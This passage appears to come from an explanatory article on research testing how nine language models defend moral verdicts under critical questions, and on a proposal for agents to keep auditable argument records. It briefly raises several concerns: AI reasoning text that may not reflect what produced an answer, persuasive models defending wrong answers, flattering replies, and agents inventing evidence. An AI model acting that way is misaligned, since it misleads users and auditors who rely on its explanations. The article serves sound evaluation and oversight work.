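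### Defending a moral verdict

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers cannot mark a model's verdict right or wrong. For *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, published in September 2026, Daan Henselmans, Derck Prinzhorn and Arno Libert tested how well nine models could defend whatever verdict they reached. They used 200 dilemmas from an existing collection, all chosen because neither option was clearly better. The test had four phases:

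1. The model gave a verdict. The researchers saved both the reasoning text it wrote beforehand and the justification it showed the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in each text and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions, once for its reasoning text and once for its justification.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored each set of answers separately.

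The scoring follows the philosopher Trudy Govier's three conditions for a good argument: acceptability, relevance and adequate grounds. These closely match the general test behind Walton's six questions. For each answer, the judges marked each condition as not met, partly met or fully met, and the researchers converted these marks to 0, 0.5 and 1. The judges then marked the whole defence in a similar way, including whether it dealt adequately with the questioning. A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any of these measures.

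Two judges scoring two texts from each of nine models on 200 dilemmas would produce 7,200 scored defences. Of these, 400 are missing because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning text, and another 22 are missing because of refusals and technical errors, which leaves 6,778.

| Model | Average score | Defences that failed | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Unknown |
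| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

Most defences succeeded. Every model averaged well above 0.5, the score for partly meeting the conditions, and almost no answers were irrelevant. Claude and Llama accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. Both usually failed because their answers gave too little support for the verdict.

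### Hedging under questioning

The weak defences were about as long as the strong ones, but more tentative. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" made up 1.34% of the text in defences with poor grounds and 0.88% in the rest. Models gave up their position or contradicted themselves in only 2.1% of defences. More often, they weakened a claim after a question challenged it.

That isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose the shop owner asks whether clause 18 covers her roof, and the chatbot changes "you can leave" to "you can leave if a court would call the leak a serious defect". This scoring could mark down the revised answer, even though it is more accurate and tells her what to check. The researchers acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasion, so either could explain Claude's high failure rate.

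### Reasoning text and justification

All eight models whose reasoning the judges could score defended their reasoning text slightly better than the justification they showed readers. On a scale from 0 to 1, individual answers defending the reasoning text scored 0.035 higher for acceptability and 0.027 higher for grounds. Relevance scores were almost perfect for both texts.

One possible explanation is that models leave trade-offs and drawbacks out of text meant for readers. Another is that the experiment gave the reasoning text an advantage. To question a model about its reasoning, the researchers had to paste that text back into the conversation, so the model had both texts to draw on. It had only the justification when they questioned it about that. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was also a summary supplied by the company. Reasoning text may not record what produced an answer,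 so a model's good defense of it doesn't show that the model decided that way.

The reasoning text and the justification also used different schemes in at least a fifth of cases for every model, and in 42% for Llama. In both, the most common scheme was to argue for an action because it served a value such as honesty. But arguments from consequences appeared in about 8% of the reasoning texts and about 16% of the justifications. A reader who saw only the justifications would overestimate how often the models' reasoning texts appealed to consequences.

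Some of these differences may be due to labelling errors. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the schemes, and earlier models often misnamed them in arguments from the debating website.

### How far to trust the judges

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the other 352 cases. That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because only 18.2% of defences failed, and two judges who each failed 18% of them at random would agree about 70% of the time. The real judges also disagreed most where failures were common, on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's.

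Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions, judged the answers and was one of the models under test. It clearly didn't favour itself, since it had the highest failure rate, and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences about as often as Claude did. GPT-5.4 was also both a judge and a model under test, and it ranked first. Using judges from other companies would show whether that ranking depends on the judge.

Llama's result is doubtful because the model often didn't follow the required answer format, so the software treated its whole reply as reasoning. The researchers also used dilemmas with no non-Western material and ran the models at a low reasoning setting.

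### Persuasive answers to critical questions

The more serious objection is that a persuasive system can also answer critical questions persuasively. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win. A model that can argue convincingly for a wrong answer can probably also write six convincing replies to defend it.

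The dilemmas can't show how often this happens, because they have no right answers. Researchers could run the same test on questions with known answers and compare how well models defend right and wrong answers. In separate work, the same team found that these models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent, so a model can defend a verdict well without holding it consistently.

A good reply supports an answer only to the extent that such a reply is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the shop owner is 75% sure that she can leave. She asks the chatbot to justify its answer, and its reply sounds satisfactory. If its replies sound satisfactory 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, her belief should rise only to 76%.

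Now suppose the chatbot quotes a clause, and she looks it up. Say the lease matches the quotation 98% of the time when the chatbot is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A match would raise her belief that the chatbot is right to 88%, and a mismatch would cut it to 9%. These rates are invented, but they show why a reply is far more useful when she can look something up.

| What she asks | A reply she can check | A reply that only adds text |
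|---|---|---|
| What is your answer based on? | The wording of clause 18 and its page in the lease | "Well-established principles of lease law" |
| Does that law cover shops? | The name of the Act and the section that says so | "Yes, it applies to your situation" |
| Does any authority disagree? | A named decision that went the other way | "Most lawyers would agree with me" |
| Is *Marsh v Delaney* really similar? | The paragraph that describes the other shop's leak | "The cases are alike in every way that matters" |
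| When did the 60 days run out? | A date, counted from her written report | "Some time ago" |
| Are you just telling me what I want to hear? | None | Any reply at all |

For the last question, she has to test the chatbot's behaviour instead, by posing as the landlord when she asks. The middle column helps only if she does the checking, and people often don't open linked sources. An unchecked page reference only makes the answer look reliable.

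A reader without the specialist knowledge to assess a reply may still notice a contradiction. In the pilot study's hiring task, GPT-4 called computational social science "a STEM subject" in one justification and "not explicitly STEM" in another.

A reply can also help by showing what information the chatbot lacks. If the reply states an assumption, such as that she reported the leak in writing, she can confirm or correct it.

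### Recording the answers before an agent acts

The shop owner can decide whether to act on the chatbot's answer, but an AI agent may act on its own answer before anyone has read it. *TRACE*, a proposal published in July 2026 by Edward Chang and Emily Chang, would require the agent to write a structured record first. Under their rule of "no durable state change without a record", the agent could not save something to its memory or approve a plan until the record contained a verdict.

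The record contains the claim, its premises and evidence, the argumentation scheme and any objections. Software looks up the scheme's critical questions and notes which ones the agent has answered, which it has dodged and which defeat the argument. The verdict can be to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim. Nobody can edit a stored record, so a correction must be a new version.

The proposal illustrates this with a flood rescue, using invented figures. A planning system proposes sending a boat through the North Channel, and a prediction model gives the trip a 92% chance of success. But the model also flags the conditions as unfamiliar, so the record marks the decision as deferred and lists the missing evidence, a current view of the channel. After a drone finds debris there, a new version of the record marks the route as rejected. A separate record supports a longer route, subject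 to a human commander's approval where the rules require it.

The record would make a persuasive but empty answer easier to catch later, because someone could compare each piece of evidence with its stated source. It would not stop an agent from inventing the evidence, and the paper acknowledges that the automatic checks test whether the entries are consistent, not whether they are true. If GPT-4 had recorded that Ferrari resembled Laura, the entry could have passed these checks, but an auditor with a staff list would soon have found that nobody called Laura worked there.

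The paper puts most weight on checks that don't depend on how good an answer sounds. Some are formal, such as testing whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. Others change the input. The verdict should change if someone removes the decisive evidence, but not if they only reword the argument. The shop owner could try this by deleting clause 18 from the lease, giving the rest to the chatbot in a new conversation and asking again. If it still says she can leave, its yes didn't depend on the clause, even if it cited the clause in its explanation.

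The proposal reports no performance results. It describes a planned comparison, over several weeks, of two otherwise identical agents, one of which must pass the checks before saving anything to memory. It commits in advance to calling the system "an archive, not an instrument" if the agent with the checks does not make fewer errors and repeat fewer of them.
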